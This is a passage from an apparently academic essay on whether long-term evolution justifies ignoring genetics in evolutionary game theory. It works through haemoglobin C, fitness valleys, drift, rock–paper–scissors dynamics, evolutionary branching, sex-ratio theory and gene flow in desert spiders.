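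Leimar (2009), in *Multidimensional convergence stability*, asked whether any condition guarantees convergence regardless of the genetic correlations between traits. If mutations are small and their pattern stays the same, convergence is guaranteed when selection always favours a change within 90 degrees of the straight line to the equilibrium. A smooth fitness peak meets this condition when fitnesses are constant, but games may not. In the example above, a population with too much fighting and normal armour does not meet it.

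### Haemoglobin C

The haemoglobin gene that has the A and S alleles also has a third allele, C. People with two copies of C have a mild anaemia and strong protection against malaria. The population geneticist Alan Templeton has used the three alleles to argue that selection need not establish the fittest genotype.

The University of Washington course reproduces Cavalli-Sforza and Bodmer's counts for all six genotypes, from 32,898 people. Rounded to one decimal place, the fitnesses are:

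| AA | AS | SS | AC | SC | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

CC is the fittest genotype, so a biologist who made the phenotypic gambit would predict a population of CC people. But suppose that C appears in a population at the A/S equilibrium, where S has a frequency of 1/9. Nearly every copy of C is then in an AC or SC person, and the average fitness of its carriers is

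(8/9) × 0.9 + (1/9) × 0.7 = 0.878.

The population's mean fitness is 0.911, so λ is about 0.96. While C is rare, selection halves its frequency about every 19 generations. If A and S stay in their usual ratio, C must reach a frequency of about 7% before enough of its copies are in CC people for selection to favour it. A population made up entirely of CC people is also stable, because AC and SC people are much less fit. Which of the two stable states a population reaches therefore depends on its history.

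#### How good the estimates are

*Haemoglobin S and haemoglobin C* (Modiano, Bancone and colleagues, 2008) gives the 1971 estimates with their margins of error. The estimated fitness of CC is 1.31 ± 0.29, based on 108 people with CC when 75 would be expected under random mating. Marriages between relatives also produce extra homozygotes, so some of this excess may not be due to survival.

The advantage of CC hardly matters while C is rare. Whether C can invade depends mainly on the fitness of AC, which is 0.89 ± 0.035. C could invade if that fitness were above about 0.94. The data therefore suggest that Templeton's conclusion is right, but they don't establish it.

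Later data support the opposite conclusion. In *Resistance to malaria in humans*, Hedrick (2012) used a study from Burkina Faso that compared the genotypes of malaria patients with those of healthy people. AC people made up 21.7% of the healthy group and 16.4% of the patients, while CC people made up 1.6% of the healthy group and 0.1% of the patients. Assuming a 10% death rate from malaria, Hedrick calculated fitnesses of 0.86 for AA, 0.94 for AC, 0.98 for AS and 1 for CC from these differences. He estimated fitnesses of 0.50 for SC and 0.11 for SS from departures from random-mating proportions.

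With these numbers, C has a λ of about 1.014 at the A/S equilibrium. Hedrick calculated that C would take about 5,000 years to rise from 1% to fixation, replacing both other alleles. Without S in the population, it would take about half as long.

The two sets of estimates differ mainly on whether one copy of C helps. Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman (2016), in *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks*, cite a review that found mild protection in AC people, but also a study in Mali that found more malaria illness in them than in AA people. In their model, where AC gives less protection than AS, S always eliminates C if both start at the same frequency, but C keeps S out if C has a sufficient head start.

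#### How C spread

Modiano and colleagues studied the DNA around the gene in the Mossi of Burkina Faso, among whom C has a frequency of 13% and S has a frequency of 5%. Recombination and mutation gradually change the DNA next to an allele, so this DNA is more varied around older alleles. Modiano and colleagues found that it was about four times as varied around C as around S, and tentatively estimated that C is 100 generations old and S is 25.

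C therefore seems to have arrived before S, so the Mossi are not an example of C overcoming an established A/S equilibrium. But they show how slowly an allele spreads when it helps mainly people with two copies. Modiano and colleagues inferred that C stayed very rare for a long time and then increased rapidly. They attribute the increase partly to population growth and partly to marriage within families and villages, which produces more CC people.

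A calculation with the 1971 fitnesses supports the idea that C could not have spread fast enough through random mating alone. If AC and AA people are equally fit and S is absent, C gains only from the few CC people. Starting from a frequency of 0.1%, it would take more than 2,000 generations to become common. For C to reach 13% within about 100 generations, either one copy must have helped somewhat or something must have made CC people more common than random mating would.

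Inbreeding could also let C invade a population at the A/S equilibrium. If F is the probability that a person inherits two copies of the same ancestral allele because their parents are related, a fraction F of the copies of a rare C allele are in CC people. Inbreeding also puts more copies of S in SS people, where selection acts against them, so S becomes rarer and does less harm to C. With the rounded 1971 fitnesses, C can invade if F is above 5%. The children of first cousins have an F of 6.25%, so about four in five children would need to have parents who are first cousins. Isolated villages can produce a similar effect without cousin marriage.

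Whether C can enter the population therefore depends on who marries whom as well as on the genotypes' fitnesses. C is still far from replacing the other alleles. *The distribution of haemoglobin C and its prevalence in newborns in Africa* estimates that about 672,000 AC children but only 29,000 CC children are born in Africa each year.

#### Why the theorem survives

The theorem about endpoints holds even if the 1971 fitnesses are correct. It implies that some imaginable allele could invade the A/S population, but not that every useful allele could. The hypothetical allele N, which protects against malaria without causing anaemia, could invade, and a dominant version of C that gave every carrier a fitness of 1.3 would spread even faster.

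The chemistry may not allow such an allele, however. A haemoglobin molecule contains two chains from this gene. Modiano and colleagues suggest that protection may depend on the share of molecules in which both chains are C. This share is nearly 100% in CC people but only about 25% in AC people, who also make A chains. They say this hypothesis may be too simple. If it is right, a change to the C chain alone might not make its full benefit dominant, and the population could remain at the A/S equilibrium for a very long time.

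### Fitness valleys

Even haploid organisms that reproduce without sex can get stuck at a less fit type. Suppose that the kickers and holders no longer mate. AB has a fitness of 1.1, ab has 1, and Ab and aB each have 0.5. A lineage of holders has to acquire two mutations to become AB, and the first is harmful. Biologists call the less fit types between two fitter ones a fitness valley.

The population can cross the valley if a lineage with the first mutation acquires the second before it dies out. Write δ for the disadvantage of the intermediate types and s for the advantage of AB. At any time, a fraction of about 2u/δ of the population carries one of the two mutations. In a population of N individuals, about 2Nu²/δ new AB individuals therefore arise each generation, and each founds a lasting lineage with a probability of about 2s. The average wait is

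δ/(4Nu²s) generations.

With 10 million individuals and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the wait for AB is more than a billion generations. If the intermediates have a disadvantage of 1% instead of 50%, the wait is still about 25 million generations. For a single mutation with the same 10% advantage as AB, it is only about 50 generations.

The mutations in this example are specific, and a real genome may have thousands of other ways to improve. Hellman and Edhan (2024), in *Game Changing Mutation*, model haploid populations that mate, with constant fitnesses and alleles that combine at random across loci. Without new mutations, such a population ends up with one genotype that no change at a single locus would improve. It stays there until a mutation creates an allele that improves it, and then moves to a fitter genotype.

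This is close to the streetcar picture. A population can leave a low peak without entering the valley next to it by acquiring an unrelated allele that is immediately useful. But that allele may not bring the population closer to AB, so the endpoint it reaches can depend on the order in which the mutations arise.

### Drift that stops adaptation early

Even if every step towards the endpoint increases fitness, the last steps may increase it too little for selection to complete them. Michael Lynch's *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) explains that selection has almost no effect on mutations whose advantage or disadvantage is much smaller than 1/Nₑ. Nₑ, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic drift. It is usually smaller than the number of individuals and ranges from about 10,000 to a billion across species. Lynch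 cites estimates that in many multicellular species, 10% to 50% of mutations have harmful effects smaller than 10⁻⁵.

Suppose that many loci affect a trait, and that at each of them one copy of the better allele gives a diploid animal an advantage of 10⁻⁵. Suppose also that mutation turns the better allele into the worse one ten times as often as the reverse. If mutations are rare and each locus evolves separately, the long-run ratio of loci with the better allele to loci with the worse one is

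e^(4Nₑs) × 1/10.

| Effective population size | Loci with the better allele |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |

The optimum is the same in all three populations, but the smallest stays far from it. Useful alleles keep replacing harmful ones in that population, so its state is not a stop in the streetcar sense. Drift and mutation undo these gains as fast as selection makes them. The exact optimum is not the most common state in such a population, a possibility that Lynch also points out.

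For the animals fighting over a territory, drift matters only when the population is small. Suppose the baseline fitness in the Hawk–Dove game is 10 and mutations change the probability of playing Hawk by 0.1. With an effective size of 1,000, the advantage of moving towards the ESS falls below 1/Nₑ when the population plays Hawk between about 60% and 73% of the time, so drift can move the average within roughly that range. With an effective size of 100,000, the range is only about a tenth of a percentage point wide. Few field workers could measure behaviour that precisely, so the prediction of 2/3 would be good enough.

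Drift is more disruptive at an ESS that nearby populations evolve away from. In the hunting game, a mutant with an effort of 0.01 has a disadvantage of only 0.001% in a population that makes no effort. In a population of 10,000, drift could establish a series of such small increases. Once the average effort exceeded about 0.11, selection for more effort would outweigh drift and take the population to the other ESS.

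### Routes that are too long

A population might also have an uphill route to a peak and every mutation it needs, but still not reach it in any reasonable time. Artem Kaznatcheev proved in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) that this can happen even when there is only one peak.

To see how an uphill route can be so long, consider three loci with two alleles each, and suppose that fitness rises at every step of this sequence:

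abc → abC → aBC → aBc → ABc → ABC → AbC → Abc

Each step changes one allele, and the population passes through all eight genotypes. Yet the last genotype differs from the first at only one locus. Each additional locus can double the length of the sequence, so with 40 loci it could contain about a trillion steps.

In this example, the population can take a shortcut straight from abc to the peak at Abc if the mutation from a to A arises at the start. Kaznatcheev showed that in some cases natural selection does not find a shortcut soon enough. On these fitness landscapes, which he calls hard, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the number of loci if beneficial mutations replace each other one at a time. When a hard landscape has many peaks, no evolutionary process is guaranteed to find any of them quickly, even with recombination or drift. This second result depends on an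 unproved assumption about computation that most computer scientists believe.

These results concern the worst cases. They show that many generations don't guarantee that a population reaches a peak. Kaznatcheev treats how common hard landscapes are as an open empirical question. The problem can't arise for a trait controlled by one or two loci, or for a trait that every useful mutation moves substantially towards the optimum. It seems more relevant to the whole organism, where thousands of loci can interact.

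### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each grows in a flask with a small, constant supply of sugar, and researchers move a sample to a fresh flask every day. They also freeze samples, so they can thaw the ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

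Conditions are nearly ideal for reaching an endpoint because the environment stays almost the same, the populations number in the millions, and reproduction is asexual. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew on average about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed.

The gains had slowed but not stopped. Wiser and colleagues compared two formulas for fitness after t generations, where a and b are positive numbers they fitted to the data:

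- a hyperbola, 1 + at/(t + b), which approaches a ceiling of 1 + a
- a power law, (1 + bt)^a, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling.

The power law fitted better. It still did in 2015, after Lenski and colleagues added more than 1,100 competitions and extended the data to 60,000 generations, so fitness had not levelled off.

A power law cannot establish that fitness will rise for ever, since fitness approaching a distant ceiling would look much the same over 60,000 generations. If the exponent a were 0.1, each doubling of the time would eventually raise fitness by only about 7%. Kaznatcheev notes that hard landscapes would make fitness gains shrink slowly in this way. But Wiser and colleagues could also explain the pattern by supposing that beneficial mutations compete with each other and have smaller effects in fitter bacteria, so the experiment does not show that the bacteria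 are on a hard landscape.

*Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* describes how many mutations are usually present at once and rise or fall in groups. Some nearly take over before a fitter lineage drives them out. This pattern in the genomes also differs from a streetcar that stops between mutations.

A particular trait can already have settled while fitness continues to rise, because the later mutations may affect something else. But continued gains in fitness make it unsafe to assume that the whole organism has finished adapting. For an animal with one generation a year, 60,000 generations would take about five times as long as the time since the last ice age, and few environments stay constant for that long.

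## Populations that stay mixed or never settle

The populations discussed so far all had an endpoint, even if some could not reach it. Weissing named two further limits of the theory. Game theory may offer no simple description of stable polymorphic populations, and many systems have no long-term stable equilibrium. The rock–paper–scissors game illustrates both limits.

### Rock–paper–scissors

Suppose a haploid, asexual species has three types. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. A winner has a fitness of 3.5, a loser has 1, and when two animals of the same type meet, each has 2.

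None of the three types is an ESS, because each loses to another type, but playing each with probability one third is an ESS. An animal that does this has an average fitness of 2.17 against any opponent, while animals that share any other strategy average less against each other. A biologist would therefore predict each behaviour to occur a third of the time.

If a third of the animals belong to each type, selection changes nothing. But if Rock becomes slightly too common, Paper increases, then Scissors, then Rock again. A full cycle takes about 19 generations, and each swing is about 39% larger than the one before. Eventually each type in turn nearly takes over the population.

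The swings grow because the population overshoots. By the time Paper has become common, the Rocks that made it successful are already declining. A population of haploid Hawks and Doves approaches the ESS from one side and never passes it, but a population with three types can circle it.

Now add 2 to all the fitnesses, so that winners have 5.5, losers 3 and equals 4. The ESS is the same as before, because its definition only compares differences in fitness. But the swings now shrink, and the population settles at a third of each type. In general, if equals have a fitness of W, winning adds a and losing subtracts b, the even mixture is an ESS whenever a is greater than b. It is stable only if

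W > ab/(a − b),

which is 3 in this example. Van Cleve gives rock–paper–scissors as a case where the ESS can be an internally unstable equilibrium. The unstable version is especially awkward for the phenotypic gambit because its genetics are exactly those that the gambit assumes, with one haploid locus and an allele for each type.

But Grafen's version of the gambit also requires alleles for mixed strategies. If a mutation produces an allele whose carriers choose among the three behaviours at random, their fitness is always 2.17. The population's mean fitness is lower than that whenever the behaviours are unequally common, and falls to almost 2 when one type has nearly taken over, so the new allele spreads as long as the swings continue. Once more than about 32% of the animals carry it, the swings shrink and the population settles at the ESS. In this case, a new mutation removes the obstacle,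 as the streetcar theory predicts.

The example also suggests why Weissing saw little hope for polymorphic populations. Of two populations with the same payoffs and average behaviour, one can be stable and the other unstable because they contain different shares of animals that randomise.

### Lizards with three kinds of male

*The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) reported a natural version of the game in a North American lizard. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* summarises how it works. Males with orange throats are very aggressive and hold large territories with several females, so they outcompete males with blue throats, who each defend about one female. Males of the third type, "sneakers", mate with females in the orange males' territories, but blue males guard their females well enough to keep sneakers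 out. The frequencies of the three types complete a cycle in about six years.

Six years of field data cover only about one cycle, too little to show whether the swings are growing, shrinking or staying the same. But a biologist who predicted constant proportions would have been wrong in most of those years. An allele for choosing a strategy at random could in theory stop such a cycle, but it is hard to see how a male could hold a large territory one day and sneak into another male's the next.

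Cycles can also arise without overshooting. If animals breed continuously instead of in separate generations, every ESS of an ordinary haploid game is stable. But Varga and Garay showed in 2024 that even then, the ESS of rock–paper–scissors can become unstable if the strategies involve slightly different waiting times, and the population can end up in a lasting cycle. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) shows that repeated mutation between the types can have the same effect, even at an arbitrarily low rate. The streetcar theory assumes that rare mutations don't destabilize an equilibrium between invasions, but in rock–paper–scissors they can.

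For diploid species, theorists have proved much less about three or more strategies than about two. The theorem by Cressman and colleagues allows any number of strategies, but only for up to three alleles at one locus. It therefore doesn't cover behaviours that depend on several loci, as fighting probably does. It also doesn't cover new mutations, because it is about internal stability.

### How selection can split a population

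A population can also become polymorphic through evolutionary branching, in which selection moves it towards a trait value and then favours rare animals with higher or lower values.

Suppose, as do van Doorn and Dieckmann (2006), in *The long-term evolution of multilocus traits under frequency-dependent disruptive selection*, that a species lives in two habitats and that each newborn ends up in one of them at random. The best trait value is 1.5 in the first habitat and −1.5 in the second. An animal's chance of surviving in each habitat is

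- v₁(z) = exp[−(z − 1.5)²/2]
- v₂(z) = exp[−(z + 1.5)²/2],

where z is its trait value. Each habitat supplies half of the breeding adults, however many animals survive there. Animals therefore compete for places only with others in the same habitat.

In a population where everyone has trait x, a rare mutant with trait y has an invasion fitness of

λ(y, x) = ½[v₁(y)/v₁(x) + v₂(y)/v₂(x)].

If everyone has a trait value of 0.5, a mutant with 0.4 has a λ of 1.06 and invades, while a mutant with 0.6 has a λ of 0.96 and disappears. Populations on either side of 0 evolve towards it in this way.

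When the trait is 0, every individual is a generalist with a 32% chance of surviving in either habitat. A mutant with a trait of 0.5 has a 61% chance in the first habitat and 14% in the second. It does 1.87 times as well as the generalists in one habitat and 0.42 times as well in the other, so its λ is 1.14. A mutant with a trait of −0.5 has the same advantage. Neither mutant can eliminate the other, because each does much better when it is rare. The population therefore splits into two types, which evolve further apart.

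*Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) gives the general conditions for branching at a trait value x*. The selection gradient must be zero there, and when y and x both equal x*,

- ∂²λ/∂y² > 0
- ∂²λ/∂y² + ∂²λ/∂x∂y < 0.

The first condition means that λ has a minimum at x*, so mutants on both sides can invade. The second means that x* is convergence stable, so nearby populations evolve towards it. In the two-habitat example, ∂²λ/∂y² is 1.25 and ∂²λ/∂x∂y is −2.25. Their sum is −1, so both conditions hold.

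If the best values were less than 1 from the middle, instead of 1.5, λ would have a maximum at 0 and the generalist would be an ESS. A biologist can tell these cases apart without genetics. Van Cleve notes that long-term evolution predicts only stable monomorphic traits, though it still identifies the points where branching begins.

For an asexual species, the biologist can calculate the outcome in the two-habitat example. Half the animals end up with a trait of 1.46 and half with −1.46, and no other trait can invade. The outcome is harder to predict in a simulation described in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics in individual-based models* (2023), where individuals compete most strongly with others like themselves. The population starts to branch because the range of traits with a high birth rate is wider than the range over which individuals compete. It then splits twice more,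 so the biologist can't tell from the conditions at a branching point how many types there will eventually be.

### From many loci to one

In a sexual species, a specialist for one habitat may mate with a specialist for the other and have offspring that are poorly suited to both habitats. Van Doorn and Dieckmann asked how the genes behind the trait would evolve in this situation.

In their standard simulation, 1,000 diploid animals mate at random. Three loci affect the trait, their effects add up, and recombination between them is free. Each allele has a one in 10,000 chance per generation of mutating, which changes its effect slightly. Over many mutations, an allele's effect can become as large as selection favours. One run, which they describe as representative, went as follows:

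| Generations | Trait | Loci |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | Evolves to 0 | Little variation at any locus |
| 10,000–30,000 | Spreads out into seven classes | Two equally common alleles with opposite effects at each locus |
| 30,000–125,000 | Covers the range between the two best values | One locus keeps its variation and the others lose theirs |
| After 125,000 | Settles into three classes | The two remaining alleles become unequal in effect and frequency |

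Variation ends up at one locus because this produces fewer intermediate animals. Suppose that the most extreme genotypes match the two habitats and that all alleles are equally common. With three equally important loci, only 3% of newborns match a habitat, because all six of an animal's alleles must push the trait in the same direction. With one locus, half of newborns are homozygotes that match a habitat, and the other half are intermediate.

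In the last phase, the number of badly adapted newborns falls further. Allele A evolves an effect of about 0.75 and allele a an effect of about −2.25. AA animals have a trait value of 1.5, which is ideal in the first habitat, and Aa animals have −1.5, which is ideal in the second. The aa animals have −4.5 and nearly all die. Half the breeding adults come from the first habitat and are mostly AA, and the rest come from the second and are mostly Aa. A quarter of the adults' alleles are therefore a, and random mating makes about 56% of newborns AA, 38% Aa and 6% aa.

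Van Doorn and Dieckmann tried up to 250 loci and ran at least 20 simulations for each set of conditions. Whenever branching occurred, only one locus eventually remained variable. They also derived equations for two loci from the invasion fitness of new alleles, which produced the same sequence. In the equations, the population passes close to several unstable equilibria, the model's closest equivalent to temporary stops, and spends a long time near each.

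The pattern held under most changes to the genetics. When the two loci recombined only 5% of the time, the second locus took about 1.5 million generations to lose its variation, compared with about 350,000 when recombination was free. Larger mutations made the runs vary more but led to similar results. With more than two habitats, more than one locus could remain variable, but there were always fewer such loci than habitats.

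### Whether this supports the streetcar theory

Selection changed the genes until most animals matched one of the habitats, much as the asexual calculation predicts. This favours the theory, because biologists can predict the outcome without knowing how many loci the population started with. In this respect, the genetic system is another trait that evolves, and it gradually stops being an obstacle.

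But the asexual calculation doesn't predict that one newborn in sixteen will have a trait of −4.5, or that AA newborns will outnumber Aa newborns by three to two. Both follow from random mating and the way the alleles' effects add up.

In another simulation, van Doorn and Dieckmann let mutations change how strongly each allele and each locus affected the trait. Variation again concentrated at one locus. The a allele then became dominant, so aa animals had the same trait as Aa animals and were equally well adapted. By generation 700,000, the population consisted of two specialist types, as in the asexual calculation. Whether the population with 6% misfits is at a terminal stop therefore depends on whether mutation can change dominance.

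The model seems to support the claim that long-term evolution removes genetic obstacles, but offers less support for ignoring genetics in practice. For an animal with one generation a year, the change to a single locus would take more than 100,000 years at the mutation rate in the standard simulation. Higher mutation rates speed up the change, and the chosen rates are in the lower half of the range estimated for real species. Until the change is complete, many animals are intermediates that do badly in both habitats. Van Doorn and Dieckmann acknowledge that they largely neglected constraints on what alleles can do. If no allele can have a large effect, they expect variation to persist at many loci.

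Some natural polymorphisms depend on a single region of the genome. *Unravelling the genes forming the wing pattern supergene in the polymorphic butterfly* concerns *Heliconius numata*, whose distinct wing patterns are inherited as if through one locus. Such a region may be a supergene, which *Genomic architecture of supergenes* defines as a set of tightly linked loci with little or no recombination between alternative combinations of alleles. A supergene keeps several loci together, which prevents mating between different types from producing a mixture of their features. In van Doorn and Dieckmann's model, by contrast, all but one locus lose their variation.

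*Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* describes a related tendency in species whose populations adapt to different places while exchanging migrants. Alleles with large effects, clustered in a few regions of the genome, can replace more scattered ones. Clustering is most advantageous at intermediate rates of migration, because low migration brings in few unsuitable alleles and too much migration prevents the populations from staying different.

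Distinct types can persist without a supergene. In the simulations of *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes*, many loci affected male courtship and parental care. Where conditions allowed several types of male to persist, one trait had a frequency of about 51% with loci scattered across the genome and about 49% in most runs with supergenes. These similar frequencies suggest that biologists may be able to predict how common a trait is without knowing where its genes are. The genetic variation could still slowly become concentrated over a much longer period. Known examples from nature are also a biased sample, because researchers can find one locus with a large effect more easily than a hundred with small ones.

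There is better evidence that selection against intermediates makes types more distinct. *Disruptive selection and the evolution of discrete color morphs* reports that green and dark *Timema* stick insects differ more on host plants whose leaves and stems differ more in colour. An experiment confirmed that the plant's colouring affects selection on the insects. These results fit the model's prediction about traits, but don't show how many loci are involved.

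### Species that keep each other changing

Van Doorn and Dieckmann's populations do eventually stop changing. Two species that affect each other's fitness may never do so.

Suppose prey hide either in trees or in grass, and each predator hunts in only one of these places. Both species are haploid and asexual, with the same generation time and a baseline fitness of 1. Prey lose 0.2 if they meet a predator that hunts where they hide, and the predator gains 0.2.

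If all the prey hide in trees, predators that hunt there take over. Prey that hide in grass then have the advantage, and once they are common, so do predators that hunt in grass. No population with only one type of prey and one type of predator can last if mutation supplies the alternatives. The only other equilibrium has half of each type in both species, and it is unstable. After a small disturbance, the two species cycle about once every 63 generations, and each swing is about 37% larger than the last.

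Alleles for choosing at random solved the problem in rock–paper–scissors but would not solve it here. They slow the growth of the swings, but the swings keep growing as long as both species include some specialists. If the swings become so large that one type dies out, there is no further change until a mutation occurs. This is only a temporary stop for the streetcar, which never reaches a terminal because the populations keep cycling.

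*Evolution as a coexistence mechanism* (2016) analyses a prey species that has two alleles and two possible predators. One allele takes over if only the first predator is present, and the other takes over if only the second is. This holds for both haploid and diploid prey, so the best defence depends on which predator is present rather than on the prey's inheritance.

In 1995, Ulf Dieckmann, Paul Marrow and Richard Law studied cycles in the traits of predators and prey. Biologists call such continuing evolution a Red Queen process, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. Éva Kisdi, Frans Jacobs and Stefan Geritz later described a cycle of branching and extinction, in which a population splits into two types, one dies out, and the survivor evolves back to the point where it can split again.

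In these systems a biologist can still use payoffs to predict the direction of the next change. If most predators hunt in trees, prey that hide in grass should become more common, whichever locus affects where they hide. To predict how common they will be in a given year, the biologist needs to know the current frequencies of the types in both species and how fast each species responds to selection, which depends partly on its genetics.

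## How far the theory justifies ignoring genetics

Whether the streetcar theory lets biologists ignore genetics depends on what they are trying to find out. They might use it to support at least four claims:

1. The trait at a lasting endpoint is a fitness optimum or an ESS.
2. The populations alive today are close to such endpoints.
3. A trait's advantage is enough to explain why a population has it.
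4. Researchers who study a trait do not need to study its genes.

One can accept the first claim and reject the others. Birch similarly distinguishes claims about where evolution stops from claims about which direction it moves, and argues that neither kind implies the other. Selection might reliably push populations towards an optimum but stop partway, or every resting point might be an optimum that populations seldom approach. He thinks Hammerstein's theorems support only a claim about where evolution stops.

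### Many genotypes, one sex ratio

In Charnov and Bull's simulations of sex determination, many different mixes of genotypes gave equal numbers of males and females, which looks like good evidence for the first claim.

An equation that Richard Shaw and Dawson Mohler published in 1953 explains why. If a fraction m of a mother's offspring are sons, and a fraction M of all offspring in the population are sons, the number of grandchildren she can expect is proportional to

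m/M + (1 − m)/(1 − M).

When M is 0.4, a mother who has only sons scores 2.5 and a mother who has only daughters scores 1.67, so sons become more common. When M is 0.5, every mother scores 2, whatever her mix of sons and daughters. A population in which every mother has 50% sons is then as stable as one in which half the mothers have 20% sons and the other half have 80%. Selection therefore leaves the genotype frequencies wherever they are when the sexes become equally common.

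Charnov later analyzed several genetic systems of sex determination and arrived at the Shaw–Mohler equation in each. According to Grodwohl and Parker, he came to regard this work as derivative because the genetic methods had mainly confirmed the phenotypic answers. Parker had found the same puzzling result in his own simulations in 1967, before he knew any of the theory.

The phenotypic approach succeeds here, but the streetcar theory explains little of that success, because the populations reached the ESS with the alleles they already had, without a long series of new mutations.

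### When inheritance sets the optimum

Shaw and Mohler's calculation follows a gene on an ordinary chromosome, which parents pass on equally to sons and daughters. But in many animals, a father passes his Y chromosome only to his sons and his X chromosome only to his daughters. Van Cleve points out that the ESS can differ from one half when the gene controlling the sex ratio is on a sex chromosome. It can also differ in haplodiploid insects, such as ants and bees, in which females are diploid and males, which develop from unfertilised eggs, are haploid.

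| Gene that controls the sex ratio | Ratio that selection favours |
|---|---|
| On an ordinary chromosome, acting in parents | Equal |
| On the Y chromosome, acting in fathers | All sons |
| On the X chromosome, acting in fathers | All daughters |
| Acting in a queen ant | Equal |
| Acting in worker ants | Three females to one male |

Suppose one male in 1,000 has a Y chromosome that makes all his offspring sons. He leaves twice as many copies of his Y as other males do, so after 10 generations about half of all males have it. After 20 generations, 99.9% do, and only about one newborn in 2,000 is female. The proof about endpoints does not apply because it assumes that carriers pass a new allele to half their offspring, and a father with this Y passes it to all of them.

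New mutations might still rescue the population. When females are scarce, a daughter leaves far more offspring than a son, so a mutation on an ordinary chromosome that restores the production of daughters will spread. Whether such a mutation arises before the females run out depends on the mutation process, and can't be predicted from the payoffs.

The figures for ants assume a colony with one queen who mated once, and males and females that take the same resources to raise. A worker inherited half her genes from her father. All her sisters have those genes, but her brothers have none of them because males have no father. Each gene from her mother has an even chance of being in any sister or brother. A sister therefore shares any given gene of hers with probability 3/4 and a brother with probability 1/4, so selection on workers favours three females to one male. The queen is equally related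 to her sons and daughters, so the colony's optimal ratio depends on whether she or the workers control it.

A biologist can work out both figures without identifying any loci, but must know that ants are haplodiploid. That is a fact about inheritance, and the phenotypic gambit replaces the real system of inheritance with a single haploid locus. Van Cleve thinks haplodiploidy is not a serious problem for the ESS method itself, because theorists can build it into their models. That seems right, although the method then no longer ignores genetics.

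#### Genes that bias their own transmission

Some alleles get into more than half of a heterozygote's eggs or sperm. Barton (2022) notes that such selfish elements may spread even if they reduce the fitness of the individuals that carry them. If a fraction k of a carrier's eggs and sperm contain the allele, and the allele lowers the carrier's fitness by a fraction s, then in a population with no other variation

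λ = 2k(1 − s).

With fair inheritance (k = 1/2), an allele that reduces its carriers' fitness by 20% has a λ of 0.8 and disappears. If animals with one copy pass it to 90% of their eggs and sperm (k = 0.9), its λ is 1.44 and it spreads. If animals with two copies are as fit as those with one, the allele takes over, and every animal is then 20% less fit than before.

This may be only another stop. A mutation at a different locus that repairs the damage has λ = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and will spread. The loss is harder to remove if the damage and the biased inheritance have the same cause. Barton also says that selection on individual genes maintains fair inheritance, even though mutations could disrupt it. So the usual formula for λ is probably safe for most traits, but nobody can tell from an animal's behaviour alone whether a particular trait is an exception.

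#### Traits that are part of the genetic system

Mutation, recombination and migration rates determine how much genetic variation a population has, and they evolve too. Marcus Feldman, Uri Liberman and others proved that in a large, randomly mating population in a constant environment, the only rates that resist invasion are the lowest possible ones. Van Cleve explains that variation does not benefit a population at equilibrium in such an environment, because new combinations are on average worse than existing ones. This result, like the theorem about endpoints, holds at any recombination rate between the locus that controls the rate and the loci that affect fitness.

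The theory fails when the environment keeps changing, as in the earlier example, where a switch every 50 generations favoured a mutation rate of about 1/50 in the absence of recombination. Selection in that example is weak, since being the wrong type reduces fitness by only 1% or 1.5%. Carja and colleagues later found that slower environmental change favours lower rates of recombination and migration, as it does for mutation, and so does more recombination between the locus that controls the rate and the loci that affect fitness.

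Here the biologist needs to know more than the general system of inheritance, because the ESS depends on how far apart two particular loci are. But we would expect a prediction about the mutation rate to depend on genetics, and we can infer little from this example about whether genetics matters when predicting how often an animal should fight.

### How close living populations are to an endpoint

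As Eshel admitted, the theory does not guarantee the second claim for any real population. Grodwohl and Parker suggest that populations may have had too few new mutations, either because too little time had passed or because they lost useful alleles by chance.

Eshel and Feldman were more specific in a 2001 passage that Birch quotes. They make the prediction depend on selection staying the same while the population moves slowly between short-term equilibria. In a newly colonised niche, they expect a population to be close to a short-term equilibrium "but not to one that is long-term stable". This condition is useful because it tells biologists where to expect the prediction to fail, but it also excludes many populations. One example is the population of 100,000 animals that had to wait 25,000 generations on average for one successful mutation. If it breeds once a year and moved into its present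 habitat at the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, it has less than a 40% chance of having acquired that mutation. Existing alleles may have brought it near the ESS anyway, as they did in the sex-ratio simulations.

#### The desert spiders

The spider *Agelenopsis aperta* lives for a year, builds a flat web with a funnel attached, and fights other spiders for territory. Susan Riechert, who studied it for decades, worked with Hammerstein to estimate the payoffs of fighting in nature and compare the predictions with the behaviour of two populations. The predictions closely matched the behaviour of the population in desert grassland, but not that of the population beside a river, where conditions are better.

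Hammerstein and Riechert suggested that gene flow, the arrival of alleles from other populations, had prevented the riverside spiders from adapting fully. *Investigation of potential gene flow limitation of behavioral adaptation* (Riechert 1993) reports that one population differed from expectation in several traits, including fighting, territory size and choice of prey. Gene flow would produce this pattern because immigrants bring alleles for all their traits. If researchers had misjudged only the payoffs of fighting, that would not explain why the spiders' choice of prey also differed from expectation, although misjudging the habitat as a whole might.

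To see how gene flow could do this, suppose that the spiders are haploid and that an allele suited to the riverside gives a 10% advantage there. Each generation, after selection, a fraction m of the riverside population consists of newcomers without the allele. Its frequency settles at

1 − m(1 + s)/s,

where s is the advantage. If 2% of the spiders are newcomers, 78% of the population has the better allele. If 5% are newcomers, only 45% has it, and if more than about 9% are newcomers the allele disappears.

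Waiting for more mutations doesn't necessarily help, because another allele with the same local advantage would face the same stream of newcomers. An allele that made spiders fight less only where food was plentiful could spread through both populations, because it would be useful by the river and harmless in the desert. But that conditional rule is harder for a mutation to produce than a slightly less aggressive spider.

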